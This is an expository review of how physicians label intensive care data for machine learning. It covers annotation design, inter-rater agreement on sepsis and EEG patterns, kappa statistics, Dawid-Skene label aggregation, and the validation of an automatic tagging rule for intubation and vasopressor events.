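An annotation project starts with a case definition. In *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care*, Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to mark when patients were being weaned from a ventilator. Published definitions of weaning conflict, so the researchers chose in advance to define it as a reduction in ventilator support aimed at removing the breathing tube. A case definition must also specify what gets a label, which may be a whole stay, an hour, or a span of time with a start and an end.

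The next step is to write instructions for the annotators. For *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, a project on intensive care alarms, the researchers reviewed earlier annotation projects, read the device manuals and interviewed seven specialists in intensive care and IT. They then refined their guidelines over repeated rounds, weighing clinical relevance against the available time, staff and data.

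Raters then need training, ideally on cases that the project will not use to measure agreement. In *Seizure-Semiology-Suite (S3)* (2026), a project outside intensive care, epilepsy specialists and student annotators labelled 76 seizure videos together while the specialists explained what each feature meant. Both groups then labelled another 75 videos independently. Kappa was 1.00 for tonic seizures (stiffening of the body), 0.84 for head turning and 0.64 for rapid eye blinking. These figures measure how well the students learned their teachers' conventions. Specialists trained elsewhere might label the same videos differently.

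Labels can represent only the kinds of patients who were sampled. Wac and colleagues included only patients who stayed at least four days and survived, so their sample contains no failed weaning that ended in death. A random sample may also contain few cases of a rare condition. If 2.9% of admissions involve sepsis, as in the German chart review, a random sample of 500 contains only about 15 cases. Many projects therefore use an enriched sample, which includes more suspected cases.

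Blinding means hiding information that could sway the rater. In *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care*, neurologists labelled recordings of brain activity to test a seizure-detection algorithm. The researchers hid the algorithm's output, because neurologists who saw it might agree with it more often and make the algorithm look more accurate. They also hid each patient's history, treatment and reason for monitoring. This kept the neurologists' judgement independent of the treating team's, but the researchers acknowledge that some patterns are hard to tell from seizures without clinical information.

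In double reading, at least two people label the same case, which reveals errors and differences of opinion but leaves less time for new cases. At 15 minutes a reading, 100 hours of physician time covers 400 stays read once, 200 read twice or 40 read by ten people. A larger training set usually improves a model, while having several raters label the same stays lets researchers estimate each rater's bias. Wac and colleagues recommend choosing the balance between more stays and more raters per stay separately for each project.

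Adjudication is meant to settle cases where raters disagree. For the seizure-detection algorithm, two neurologists read each recording, and the researchers added reviewers to try to reach a majority. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, reviewers looked for status epilepticus, a dangerously prolonged seizure, in 604 recordings. A majority found it in eight, but in 29 others no label had a clear majority. The researchers counted all 29 as negative when measuring the algorithm's performance. With only eight positives, relabeling even a few of the 29 as positive could change the measured sensitivity a great deal.

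### Strict and loose instructions

Detailed instructions should make raters agree more often, but they can also remove the judgement that makes an expert label useful. If a project tells its reviewers to follow the same steps as a Sepsis-3 program, careful reviewers will agree almost perfectly, but their labels will match the ones the program produces without them. Reviewers who are asked for their own opinion on whether the patient had sepsis can correct the rule's mistakes, but they will disagree more.

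Raters who apply the same written criteria can still disagree, because they have to judge whether each case meets them. In *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus*, two raters applied the same criteria to 469 brain-wave recordings and scored 107 of them differently, with a kappa of 0.55. In 33% of these disagreements, the raters differed over whether slow waves met the criterion for rhythmic activity, and in 29% over whether a pattern was fluctuating. Typically, one rater saw a fluctuating rhythm, which counts as possible status epilepticus, and the other saw irregular slow waves.

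The researchers could define "fluctuating" by a number, such as a minimum change in frequency within a set time. Raters would then agree more, but software could also measure the change, and the label would no longer depend on expert judgment. A workable compromise is to fix the question, the unit, the evidence and the permitted answers, but let the physician decide how to weigh the evidence. It also helps to ask physicians for their reasons. A note such as "low blood pressure, probably from bleeding" shows whether the physician has added anything to the rule, and later researchers can check the reason against the record.

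### How clinicians annotate a stay

Wac and colleagues studied this work to design software for it. They recruited seven clinicians with experience of mechanical ventilation, six of them junior doctors, from a hospital trust in Bristol, England. A pilot with an intensive care consultant and two machine learning specialists had helped them choose the admissions and measurements. In a single workshop of about 45 minutes, all seven annotated the same five admissions from MIMIC-IV, the later version of the Boston database.

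The researchers printed each admission as a table laid out like the hospital's computer system, with a column for every hour and a row for every measurement. The clinicians had pens and highlighters but no instructions on how to draw a label. One observer took notes, and the researchers sorted them by the stages of Norman's interaction cycle, a design research model of how people plan an action, carry it out and check the result.

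The clinicians skimmed the data for the whole stay, focused on a few rows, marked a period, then reread the data with the mark in place and often moved it. Some began with the removal of the breathing tube and worked backwards to the start of weaning, which a bedside physician could not do because the tube is still in place when weaning begins. Several wrote their reasons beside the label, such as a drop in the oxygen delivered, or underlined the values that had persuaded them.

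From these observations and their own discussions, the researchers drew up 11 requirements for a digital tool, grouped into four domains.

| Domain | What the tool should provide |
|---|---|
| Annotating single admissions (5) | A view of the whole stay and the patient's demographics; free choice of whether to mark the start or the end first; easy changes to a label shown on top of the data; room for comments, confidence and relevant measurements; a smooth move to the next admission |
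| Semi-automated annotation (3) | One continuous loop of labelling and checking; a view of any admission with its automatic label and the reason for it; summary statistics for the whole dataset |
| Operational constraints (2) | Remote access at any time; fast responses |
| Use in machine learning (1) | Adjustable assignment of admissions to annotators, with a record of who made each label |

Under the semi-automated requirements, the physician describes a labelling strategy, sees its effect across the dataset and revises it, instead of judging each stay. This saves a great deal of time, but the result is a rule written by a physician.

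The list is a sensible starting point, but it has not been tested. Most participants were junior, a single observer could not watch seven people closely, and weaning may call for different annotation habits than sepsis. The researchers studied how clinicians annotate but did not measure their accuracy, so the workshop provides no evidence that a tool meeting all 11 requirements would produce better labels, although it might produce them faster.

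### What it costs to read every stay

Researchers rarely ask physicians to label a whole database because it would take too long. If a physician needed 15 minutes for each of 72,650 intensive care stays, one reading of the database would take about 18,000 hours, or about ten years of work at 1,800 hours a year. Having two physicians read every stay would double that, and any adjudication would add more time.

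The 15 minutes is an assumption, but measured times are similar. In *Automated Long-Term EEG Review*, four reviewers read brain-wave recordings of up to 24 hours from each of 20 critical care patients. They took 12 minutes per patient on average, with individual reviewers' averages ranging from 9.1 to 15.2 minutes. Over 72,650 patients, that difference would add up to more than 7,000 hours. The Bristol workshop allowed about nine minutes per admission, which would reduce the total for one reading to about 11,000 hours, or six physician-years.

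The brain-wave reviewers looked at only one kind of signal, and the Bristol clinicians looked at a short list of measurements related to ventilation. A physician judging sepsis would also read notes, culture results, imaging reports and drug orders, so an estimate of 15 minutes may well be too low.

Smaller projects are feasible. The German chart review covered 10,334 patients, which at 15 minutes each would take one physician about 2,600 hours, or roughly a year and a half of work. But physicians would have to reread at least some of the charts to label a second condition or apply a substantially changed definition. A program can apply SOFA-2 to an old database in an afternoon, whereas physicians who labelled it under the old score would have to review many of the cases again.

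### Labelling brain waves with 124 raters

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It can reveal seizures without visible convulsions and several seizure-like patterns that may also damage the brain. In *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) collected expert labels for these patterns in EEGs from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, with 124 raters scoring 50,697 segments.

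For each judgement, a rater saw 50 seconds of EEG on a web page and labelled the middle ten seconds as a seizure, one of four seizure-like patterns, or "other". Two of the four patterns consist of discharges that repeat at regular intervals, and two consist of rhythmic slow waves. In each pair, one pattern affects mainly one side of the brain and the other affects both. Specialists at 18 centres could take part remotely because nearly everything they needed was on the screen. Sepsis is much harder to label from short excerpts, because even an hour of data seldom contains enough evidence for a diagnosis.

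The labelling still took a lot of time. The companion paper, *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023), analysed 30 specialists, who scored a median of about 6,290 segments each, with one scoring 45,267. If each segment took 15 seconds, the median specialist would have spent about 26 hours on the task and the most prolific one about 190. Together, the 50,697 segments cover only 141 hours of EEG. There were 6,095 recordings with a median length of 18 hours, so the experts labelled roughly 1/800 of the recorded EEG.

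Many segments also needed several readings, because two specialists chose the same label only 52% of the time. The supplement to the first paper, *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* (2023), cites earlier work suggesting that a stable consensus takes about ten experts. Only 9,129 segments were scored by at least ten of the 20 physicians who had specialist training and had each scored at least 1,000 segments.

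The researchers then used software to divide each recording into periods in which the signal stayed much the same, and gave every segment in a period the label of the one the experts had scored. This increased the number of well-labelled segments from 9,129 to 71,982. Copying labels makes sense when a seizure lasts several minutes, but it adds no new expert opinions, and a mistaken consensus affects about eight segments on average.

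Jing and colleagues used these labels to train a neural network called SPaRCNet. They compared it with each of the 20 experts, using the majority label of the other 19 as the reference standard. They counted the network as better than an expert if the expert's sensitivity and false-alarm rate fell below the network's ROC curve. By this measure, it outperformed 45% of the experts on seizures, 75% on one-sided rhythmic slow waves, and 20% on one-sided periodic discharges. In a preliminary test, experts who worked from the network's output took an average of 2.12 minutes to review a 12-hour recording. Labels that took many specialists many hours to make could therefore shorten later reviews, although reviewers who start from a model's suggestions are no longer blind to the model's output.

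### What researchers have built on the EEG labels

Other projects have reused the same labels. A preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), used them to train ProtoPMed-EEG, a model meant to help clinicians by making its reasoning visible. In 2024, a public competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, used part of the collection. Albumentations' *HMS* page lists a prize pool of $50,000 and 3,507 competitors in 2,767 teams. The organisers released 106,800 labelled segments from 1,950 patients and kept hidden a separate test set in which every segment had at least ten expert labels.

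Sun, Si and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Classifier of Harmful Brain Activities for Clinical Usage*, trained a smaller model on the competition data, and its score on the hidden test set ranks second among the 2,767 teams. They first trained it on every segment, giving more weight to those with more expert labels, and then refined it on segments with ten or more. By their count, only 596 of the 20,933 segments labelled as seizures in the public data had ten or more expert opinions, and the rest had between one and seven.

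Labels based on few votes can look more reliable than they are. Sun and colleagues compared individual experts' votes with the majority label. The experts' sensitivity for seizures was 87.5% on segments with seven or fewer votes and 60.6% on segments with ten or more. The two groups of segments may differ in difficulty, but part of the gap arises because each expert's vote counts toward the majority label. When only one expert has voted, agreement is always perfect. Jing and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving each expert's own vote out of the reference label used to score that expert.

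The public files keep the number of votes for each pattern as well as the majority label, so later researchers can choose how to treat disagreement. *Wave2Word* (2026) describes a model trained on the same files to match EEG segments with written descriptions. But the six categories are too coarse for some newer uses. In *CerebraGloss*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that could interpret an EEG in detail. They name the scarcity of fine-grained expert annotations as a key bottleneck, so they generated their training data automatically.

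## What happens when physicians disagree

Physicians who label the same cases often disagree. Researchers have to turn the physicians' labels into one set before they can train or test a model, and the method they choose can change the model.

### Eleven consultants and sixty cases

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model on each physician's labels and compared the results. They drew 60 hourly snapshots of intensive care patients at random from 80,291 records at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow. Each snapshot gave the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline (drugs that support the circulation), the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas, blood oxygen saturation, mean arterial pressure and heart rate. Eleven consultants scored every snapshot from A, a stable patient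 on little or no support, to E, a patient with extreme values who is probably on heavy support.

Fleiss's kappa was 0.383, which is fair agreement on a common scale. The consultants used the ratings differently. One of them, code-named C2, rated two patients C and six E, while C8 rated 22 patients C and one E.

The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's 60 labels, then ran the 11 models on HiRID, a public intensive care database from Bern in Switzerland. They chose HiRID over the Boston database because its patients were closer to Glasgow's in severity. In Bern, 31.5% of admissions received adrenaline or noradrenaline, compared with 5.9% in Boston. The test set had 2,600 snapshots, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a death.

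The models agreed poorly. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.255 across pairs of models and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Fleiss's kappa was 0.174 for patients about to be discharged and 0.267 for those about to die. The researchers take this as a sign that clinicians agree more about dying patients than about discharge. But these figures measure agreement between models, and a model trained on 60 examples adds its own errors. No consultant labeled the same snapshot twice, so the study cannot separate differences between consultants from each consultant's own inconsistency.

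### Are "learnable" labels better labels?

Sylolypavan's team also measured learnability, which is how well a model could predict a consultant's labels on snapshots it had not trained on. The models reproduced between 50% and 77% of the labels, and only consultants C2, C4 and C8 scored above 70%. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants classified 25.4% of the Bern snapshots correctly, compared with 43.8% for a model trained on the majority vote of C2, C4 and C8 alone. The team concludes that a project should test learnability first and leave the less learnable experts out of the consensus.

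The detailed results support this advice less strongly. A model scored a point only if it output A for a patient about to leave or E for a patient about to die.

| Source of the answers | Correct among 1,300 discharges | Correct among 1,300 deaths | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of C2 | 1,064 | 239 | 50.1% |
| Model of C4 | 1,070 | 34 | 42.5% |
| Model of C8 | 970 | 7 | 37.6% |
| Model of C9 | 556 | 354 | 35.0% |
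| Model of C10 | 156 | 320 | 18.3% |
| "A" for every patient | 1,300 | 0 | 50.0% |

Labelling every patient A would have given more correct answers than either majority-vote model or any consultant's model except C2's, which would have had three more correct. C8's model identified 7 of 1,300 deaths, which is unsurprising because it was trained on only one example of an E.

Discharge and death are also poor stand-ins for a correct score. The consultants judged how ill a patient was at one moment, and were not asked to predict who would leave or die within the hour. A patient scored B may be ready for a ward, but the test counts every B as an error. A model trained on the scores of a consultant who reserves A for patients on no support would therefore do badly on the test, however sensible those scores were.

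A second experiment, on 1,064 Bern patients, gave the opposite result. The researchers took a weighted average of each model's scores over the last five hours and used looser cut-offs, counting 3 or less (A to C) as a discharge and 4 or more as a death. The models of C11 and C9, the consultants with the least learnable labels, classified the most patients correctly (551 and 542), and those of C4 and C8 classified the fewest (457 and 452). The majority vote of the three consultants with learnable labels was correct for 480 patients, and the majority vote of all 11 for 473. The correlation between learnability and performance was −0.51, compared with 0.51 in the first experiment.

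A consultant's labels may be easy for a model to learn because the consultant applies something close to a simple rule. C4's choice of an A, for example, depended mostly on noradrenaline. A consultant who weighs all six values together may be just as consistent, but a model may need far more than 60 examples to learn the pattern. The researchers accept that low learnability can mean either inconsistent or more complex judgement. If it means more complex judgement, filtering by learnability discards what a project hires experts to provide.

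They also argue that there may be no "super expert" whose labels a project should prefer. Their evidence is indirect, because the labels were anonymous and they did not know which consultants were senior. The study does show that the choice of consultant matters, since models that differed only in who had supplied the 60 labels classified between 15% and 50% of snapshots correctly.

### Three possible answers at seven hospitals

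*Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit* covers physicians who had real patients and far more information than the six numbers the Glasgow consultants saw. The researchers enrolled 249 adults in intensive care at seven US hospitals between 2013 and 2016 (trial NCT02127502). Every patient had at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate. The physicians had to choose between sepsis, if an infection explained the signs, systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), if something else did, and "indeterminate". The study used the older definition of sepsis, which does not require organ dysfunction.

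Each patient received four assessments:

- The attending physician judged within 24 hours of admission, before any culture results.
- A site investigator, who was a specialist in lung and intensive care medicine or infectious diseases, judged from the data available at about the same time, without examining the patient.
- Two site investigators read the record after discharge, including cultures and scans, and a third physician voted if they disagreed.
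- Three outside physicians judged from case forms, which included the site investigators' conclusion.

| Assessments compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Attending physician and site investigator, both at admission | 0.64 |
| Attending physician and site investigators at discharge | 0.58 |
| Attending physician and outside panel | 0.53 |
| Site investigator at admission and outside panel | 0.64 |
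| Site investigators at discharge and outside panel | 0.76 |

The attending physician's first impression agreed less and less with later assessments as the assessors had more information and were further removed from the case. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.76 in the last row is an upper limit, because the outside panel had read the site investigators' answer before giving its own.

The panel and the attending physician gave different answers for 70 patients (28%). For 55 of these, one side answered "indeterminate". For the other 15 (6% of all patients), one side answered sepsis and the other SIRS. Requiring a yes or no answer would make much of this uncertainty look like contradiction, while allowing "indeterminate" means deciding how a model should handle those cases. The site investigators' consensus and all three panellists agreed on sepsis for 69 patients and on SIRS for 106,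 which left 74 (30%) without a unanimous label.

Respiratory infections caused the most disagreement. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that assumes guesses would spread evenly over the three answers. Between early and late assessments, it averaged 0.24 for respiratory infections and 0.70 for infections elsewhere in the body. Agreement among the late assessments of respiratory patients, which drew on more information, was higher, but still only about 0.50. The group had only 49 patients, but the result makes clinical sense, because fluid from a failing heart can look like pneumonia on an X-ray and a positive sputum culture may only show bacteria that normally live in the airway.

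Physicians had given antibiotics to 60 of the 106 patients whom every late reviewer classified as having SIRS. A program applying the Sepsis-3 criteria would count those orders as a suspected infection if a culture accompanied them. Immunexpress, which develops a blood test to tell sepsis from SIRS, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers. The company benefits from evidence that physicians are unsure, although the agreement figures do not depend on its test.

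### The same written cases for everyone

Physicians at the seven hospitals made their judgments at different times and from different information. A survey can remove both differences. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) sent five written cases to about 575 physicians, mostly intensive care specialists, and 94 completed the survey. Each case described the whole hospital course, so nobody had to guess how the illness would develop. The physicians classified each case as SIRS, sepsis, severe sepsis, septic shock or none of these.

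Agreement among the physicians, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.29. In one case, a patient with a history of heart failure and a possible pneumonia developed shock and respiratory failure. Of the physicians, 34% answered septic shock and 30% answered "none of the above". The fifth case was deliberately obvious, with bacteria in the blood, failure of several organs and death, and 96% called it septic shock. When that case was excluded, kappa fell to 0.11.

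Reducing the answers to two categories, severe sepsis or septic shock versus everything else, did not improve agreement (kappa 0.23). Based on the published shares, two physicians picked at random would have agreed on this simpler question about 52% of the time over the four harder cases, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. Agreement was also no better among the 45 physicians who felt strongly confident in using the definitions (kappa 0.28).

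Physicians who decided against severe sepsis gave written reasons in 172 instances. In 49% of these, they agreed that the patient had an infection but thought organ dysfunction was absent or too mild. In 22%, they accepted both but did not think the infection had caused the organ dysfunction, and in 19% they saw organ dysfunction without infection. Only one explanation revealed a misunderstanding of the definition. Better training in the definitions would therefore probably do little to reduce disagreement, because the physicians disagreed about the patients.

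Only 17% of the physicians who received the survey completed it, and most of those worked at academic hospitals in the northeastern United States. Rhee and colleagues expect that respondents know more about sepsis than nonrespondents, which would make the true agreement even lower. But the cases were difficult, and a random sample of real patients would include more obvious ones.

Physicians also disagree about outcomes other than sepsis. In *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients*, 21 intensive care specialists in one Canadian hospital network judged five written cases. Their kappa was 0.15 for whether the patient would survive intensive care and 0.22 for survival to hospital discharge. In a small emergency care survey, *Variability in Provider Assessment of Sepsis and Potential of Host Response Technology*, estimates of the probability of sepsis in two common presentations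 also varied widely. Cytovale, which makes a sepsis test, sponsored the survey.

### Why studies report such different agreement

Published kappas for agreement between physicians on sepsis range from 0.11 in the harder survey cases to near-perfect among bedside physicians in Mannheim. The way each study set up its comparison explains much of this range, and differences in skill are unlikely to account for it.

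The mix of patients alone can change kappa substantially. *Discordant identification of pediatric severe sepsis by research and clinical definitions* compared physicians' diagnoses with consensus criteria in 6,925 children in intensive care. One method or the other identified severe sepsis in 706 children, and both did so in 301. Overall agreement was 94%, but it was 43% among the 706, and kappa was 0.57. If the study had kept those 706 children but only 706 of the 6,219 whom neither method flagged, kappa would have been about 0.38 with the same disagreements. An enriched sample also leaves out easy negatives, so its kappa is a poor guide to agreement across a whole ward.

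When a sample is very lopsided, kappa can be low even though the raters usually agree. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters checked question-and-answer pairs, and each approved 95% of them. They gave the same verdict on 90.4% of the pairs, slightly less than the 90.5% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.011. Gwet's AC1 for the same data was 0.894. Neither figure is very informative alone, so a study of a rare condition should publish the full table of both raters' answers.

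The number of categories matters when raters differ by small steps. *Resolving Differences of Opinion between Medical Experts*, by Sleeman, Kostadinov and colleagues, describes the exercise that produced the Glasgow labels. When one clinician whose answers were unlike everyone else's is left out, pairs of clinicians gave different scores to an average of 28 of the 60 snapshots, but differed by two or more steps on fewer than three. Ordinary kappa counts A against B as heavily as A against E, so it makes this group look more divided than it was. Weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses. Merging categories can also reduce the effect of near misses, but only if the disagreements fall inside the merged group. In the survey by Rhee's team, they fell across the dividing line, so two categories produced no better agreement than five.

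Raters also agree more when they see the same evidence, provided it bears on the question. At the seven hospitals, the site investigator's agreement with the panel rose from 0.64 at admission to 0.76 at discharge, when the record included cultures and scans. Part of that rise came from the panel's access to the discharge conclusion. The survey physicians knew the whole course of each case and still disagreed, because no result could show whether an infection had caused a failing kidney.

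Discussion raises agreement further, and physicians on the same ward discuss their patients every day. Several studies in which physicians reviewed charts for severe sepsis reported kappas of 0.6 to 0.8. Rhee and colleagues point out that these reviewers had trained on shared cases, used standard forms and tried to reconcile their differences, none of which happens in ordinary practice. As with the students who labelled seizure videos, such agreement mainly shows that a team applies its own conventions consistently.

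If raters discuss every case from the start, nobody can measure their disagreement. In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026), a study of the side effects of a drug for a genetic disorder, the clinicians labelled as a group, so the researchers could not calculate agreement. The paper describes this as a limitation of its reference standard. Collecting independent labels before the discussion avoids the problem and adds little work.

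### Majority vote and discussion

Majority vote is the simplest way to combine labels. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the raters share mistakes, and it can disappear if one rater is much better than the others, because the vote counts them all equally.

Raters can also adjudicate disagreements by discussing them with each other. Sleeman and colleagues tested this by pairing ten of the Glasgow clinicians on a website where each could see the other's scores, leave comments and change a label. The five pairs began with 11 snapshots on which they differed by two steps. They reached full agreement on seven and came within one step on the other four.

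Discussion can produce a label that neither clinician chose at first. In one case, a patient had low oxygen saturation on the maximum oxygen setting, a fast heart rate and a low to normal blood pressure. One clinician chose E and the other chose C. The one who chose C explained that, from the numbers, the patient seemed to be struggling to breathe and to need a breathing tube, but had no obvious need for drugs to support the circulation. The one who chose E thought the patient might already have a tube, but accepted that the absence of such drugs was a reason not to choose E. They settled on D. In four of the seven full agreements, both clinicians moved one step in this way, to a label that no vote between them could have produced.

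The outcome of discussion also depends on which clinicians take part. Besides the 11 larger differences, the pairs could revise snapshots on which they were one step apart. One pair changed 21 of its 22, while another changed none of its 18. The final labels therefore reflect how willing each clinician was to give way. The researchers could not check whether the revised labels were more accurate, because the hospital had anonymised the patients. Some disagreements also remain after adjudication. At the seven hospitals, the third physician matched neither of the first two for eight of the 249 patients, which the researchers call inherent diagnostic noise.

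### Estimating each rater's error rates

A statistical alternative weights each vote by the rater's reliability. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed the standard model for facts in patient records whose true answer is unknown. In their model, each patient has a true state that nobody observes, and each rater has a fixed probability of giving each answer for each true state. With two states, the rater's sensitivity and specificity determine these probabilities.

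Take three physicians and a condition that 40% of patients have. The first has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. The other two both have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8. For one patient, the first physician answers yes and the other two answer no. To find the probability of disease, multiply the prevalence by the chance of these three answers in a patient who has the condition:

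0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0324

Then do the same for a patient without it:

0.6 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0192

The probability of disease is 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.0192), or about 63%, so the patient probably has the condition even though the majority voted no. The following table gives this probability for every combination of answers.

| First physician | Other two | Patients per 1,000 | Majority vote | Probability of disease |
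|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both yes | 178 | Yes | 99% |
| Yes | One yes | 161 | Yes | 94% |
| Yes | Both no | 52 | No | 63% |
| No | Both yes | 42 | Yes | 46% |
| No | One yes | 199 | No | 8% |
| No | Both no | 368 | No | 1% |

The majority vote has a sensitivity of 0.868 and a specificity of 0.944, both slightly lower than the first physician's alone. With a cut-off at 50%, the model would follow the first physician every time. The other two physicians' answers still help separate patients with a 99% probability of having the condition from those with a 63% probability. A project can use these probabilities in training or send the 94 uncertain patients per 1,000 to a panel. If only 10% of patients had the condition, a lone yes from the first physician would imply a probability of 22%, and the majority's no would more likely be right.

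In practice, nobody knows the physicians' error rates in advance. Dawid and Skene estimate them from the physicians' disagreements, using the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the algorithm's steps for a newer use, combining labels from language models.

1. Give each patient a starting probability of disease, such as the share of yes votes.
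2. Treat these probabilities as if they were the truth, and calculate the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity from them.
3. Use the new figures to recalculate every patient's probability, by the multiplication shown above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

If a rater often disagrees with others who agree among themselves, the method estimates high error rates for that rater and gives their ratings little influence. According to the same paper, the method does better than majority vote when raters make different kinds of errors. It has long been used in medicine. In one example in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020), anaesthetists rate patients' health. With two categories, the method becomes the model that Hui and Walter published in 1980, now the traditional form of latent class analysis.

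For a yes/no label, the estimates need at least three raters. Three raters can produce eight combinations of answers, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence. Two raters supply three numbers for five unknowns, so their disagreements alone are not enough to determine who is right. The estimates also need enough cases. On a five-point scale each rater has 20 unknown error rates, and 60 snapshots are very few for estimating them, especially for a consultant who gave only one E.

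The multiplication is valid only if raters' errors are independent given the true state. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) states this assumption explicitly when it uses the model to combine seizure detectors. The assumption fails when the same misleading X-ray leads several physicians to the same wrong label. The model then overestimates their accuracy and underestimates that of the one physician who was right. With only three raters, the data can't be used to test the assumption, because the model needs all seven available numbers to estimate its seven unknowns.

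The basic model also treats all patients with the same true state as equally difficult, although nearly all the survey physicians recognised one case of septic shock and disagreed on the others. An extension, GLAD, gives each case its own difficulty, so that a capable rater's advantage shrinks on hard cases. Neither version suits a condition that comes in degrees. *AGORA* (2026), which concerns ratings by language models, shows that if the underlying quality is continuous, the Dawid-Skene estimates converge to the best-fitting set of classes instead of the truth, however many items the raters score. Severity of illness, which the Glasgow consultants had to divide into five lettered categories, is probably continuous.

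## How a rule is checked against physicians' labels

Researchers usually check a rule against physicians' labels because they have nothing better, even though physicians disagree with one another. Typically, they apply the rule to a sample of stays, physicians label the same stays separately, and the researchers count how often the labels match. The physicians may be those at the bedside, as in some sepsis studies, or reviewers who read the record later. The result depends on how the researchers chose the stays, which stays the physicians read, and how the labels were matched in time.

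### A rule for intubation and vasopressors

Jeddah, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of an Automatic Tagging System for Identifying Respiratory and Hemodynamic Deterioration*, checked a rule for two events that staff record as they happen. A respiratory event was a non-elective intubation. A haemodynamic event, meaning a failure of the circulation, was the start of a vasopressor or an inotrope (a drug that strengthens the heartbeat). They wanted labels for 72,650 stays between 2006 and 2017 in seven intensive care units covered by the University of Massachusetts, to train models that predict both events.

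The rule took the start of a vasopressor from the medication record. It identified intubation from an explicit entry, a combination of ventilator and monitor readings, or certain combinations of entries about the patient's care. It also required six hours of data before an event, with at least two readings an hour of heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, which excluded events in the first six hours of a stay. A second intubation counted only if it came more than 12 hours after staff had removed the previous tube. A second vasopressor start counted only if the previous drug had stopped at least six hours earlier.

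The researchers drew 500 stays for the check. The database lists mechanical ventilation for only 10.2% of stays and vasopressors for 14.4%, so they enriched the sample. They first ran the automatic tags and split the database into stays with a presumed respiratory event, a presumed haemodynamic event or neither. They then took 166 or 167 stays from each group, balanced by age, sex, unit and length of stay. In the resulting sample, 43.6% of patients were ventilated and 48.0% received vasopressors.

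Five physicians each read the full records of 100 stays, including notes and scans, without seeing the rule's labels or each other's. Other reviewers also read 400 of these stays to measure agreement between physicians, and the original reviewers reread 100 to measure their own consistency. The researchers counted a true positive when the rule's label for an event and the physician's were within 60 minutes of each other.

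| | Physician marked an event | Physician marked no event |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory: rule marked an event | 117 | 29 |
| Respiratory: rule marked no event | 25 | 339 |
| Haemodynamic: rule marked an event | 167 | 52 |
| Haemodynamic: rule marked no event | 16 | 292 |

According to the paper, all calculations used the stay as the unit. But there were only 500 stays, and the respiratory counts add up to 510 and the haemodynamic counts to 527. The tables must therefore count some stays more than once, probably because a stay can contain several events. The negatives, by contrast, seem to be whole stays in which nobody marked anything.

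The unit of counting matters most for specificity. If the 500 stays were at least as long as the database's average of 90 hours, they lasted at least 45,000 hours. If the researchers had counted every hour without an event as a true negative, the same 29 false respiratory marks would have given a specificity above 99.9% instead of 92.1%. A specificity is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states the unit.

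### Comparing the rule with a second physician

The researchers' main measure was overall agreement, and they also published the tables above, from which anyone can calculate the rule's kappa.

| Measure | Respiratory | Haemodynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 91.3% |
| Specificity | 92.1% | 84.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 80.1% | 76.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 93.1% | 94.8% |
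| Overall agreement | 89.4% | 87.1% |
| Kappa, rule and physician (calculated from the counts) | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Kappa, two physicians | 0.64 to 0.93 | 0.55 to 0.84 |
| Kappa, same physician twice | 0.80 and 0.89 | 0.80 and 0.91 |

For both events, the rule's kappa falls within the range of kappas between physicians, so the rule agreed with a physician about as well as another physician did. Physicians agreed with their own repeat labels better than the rule agreed with the physicians.

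When a rule agrees with physicians only as often as they agree with each other, the result suggests that the rule makes errors about as often as a single physician. Suppose two physicians each get 90% of yes/no cases right and make their mistakes independently. They agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. A rule that made no mistakes would agree with each of them in 90% of cases. A rule that agrees with each of them in only 82% of cases therefore makes some errors, even though some of its apparent errors are the physicians' mistakes.

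Jeddah and colleagues instead checked whether the rule's overall agreement fell inside the 95% confidence intervals for agreement between physicians. It did for respiratory events, but for haemodynamic events it fell inside only three of the six intervals. The researchers describe this result as minimal extra variability. The test is lenient because a smaller comparison between physicians has a wider interval, which makes it easier for the rule to pass. To show that a rule is as good as a physician, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept and then rule out anything larger.

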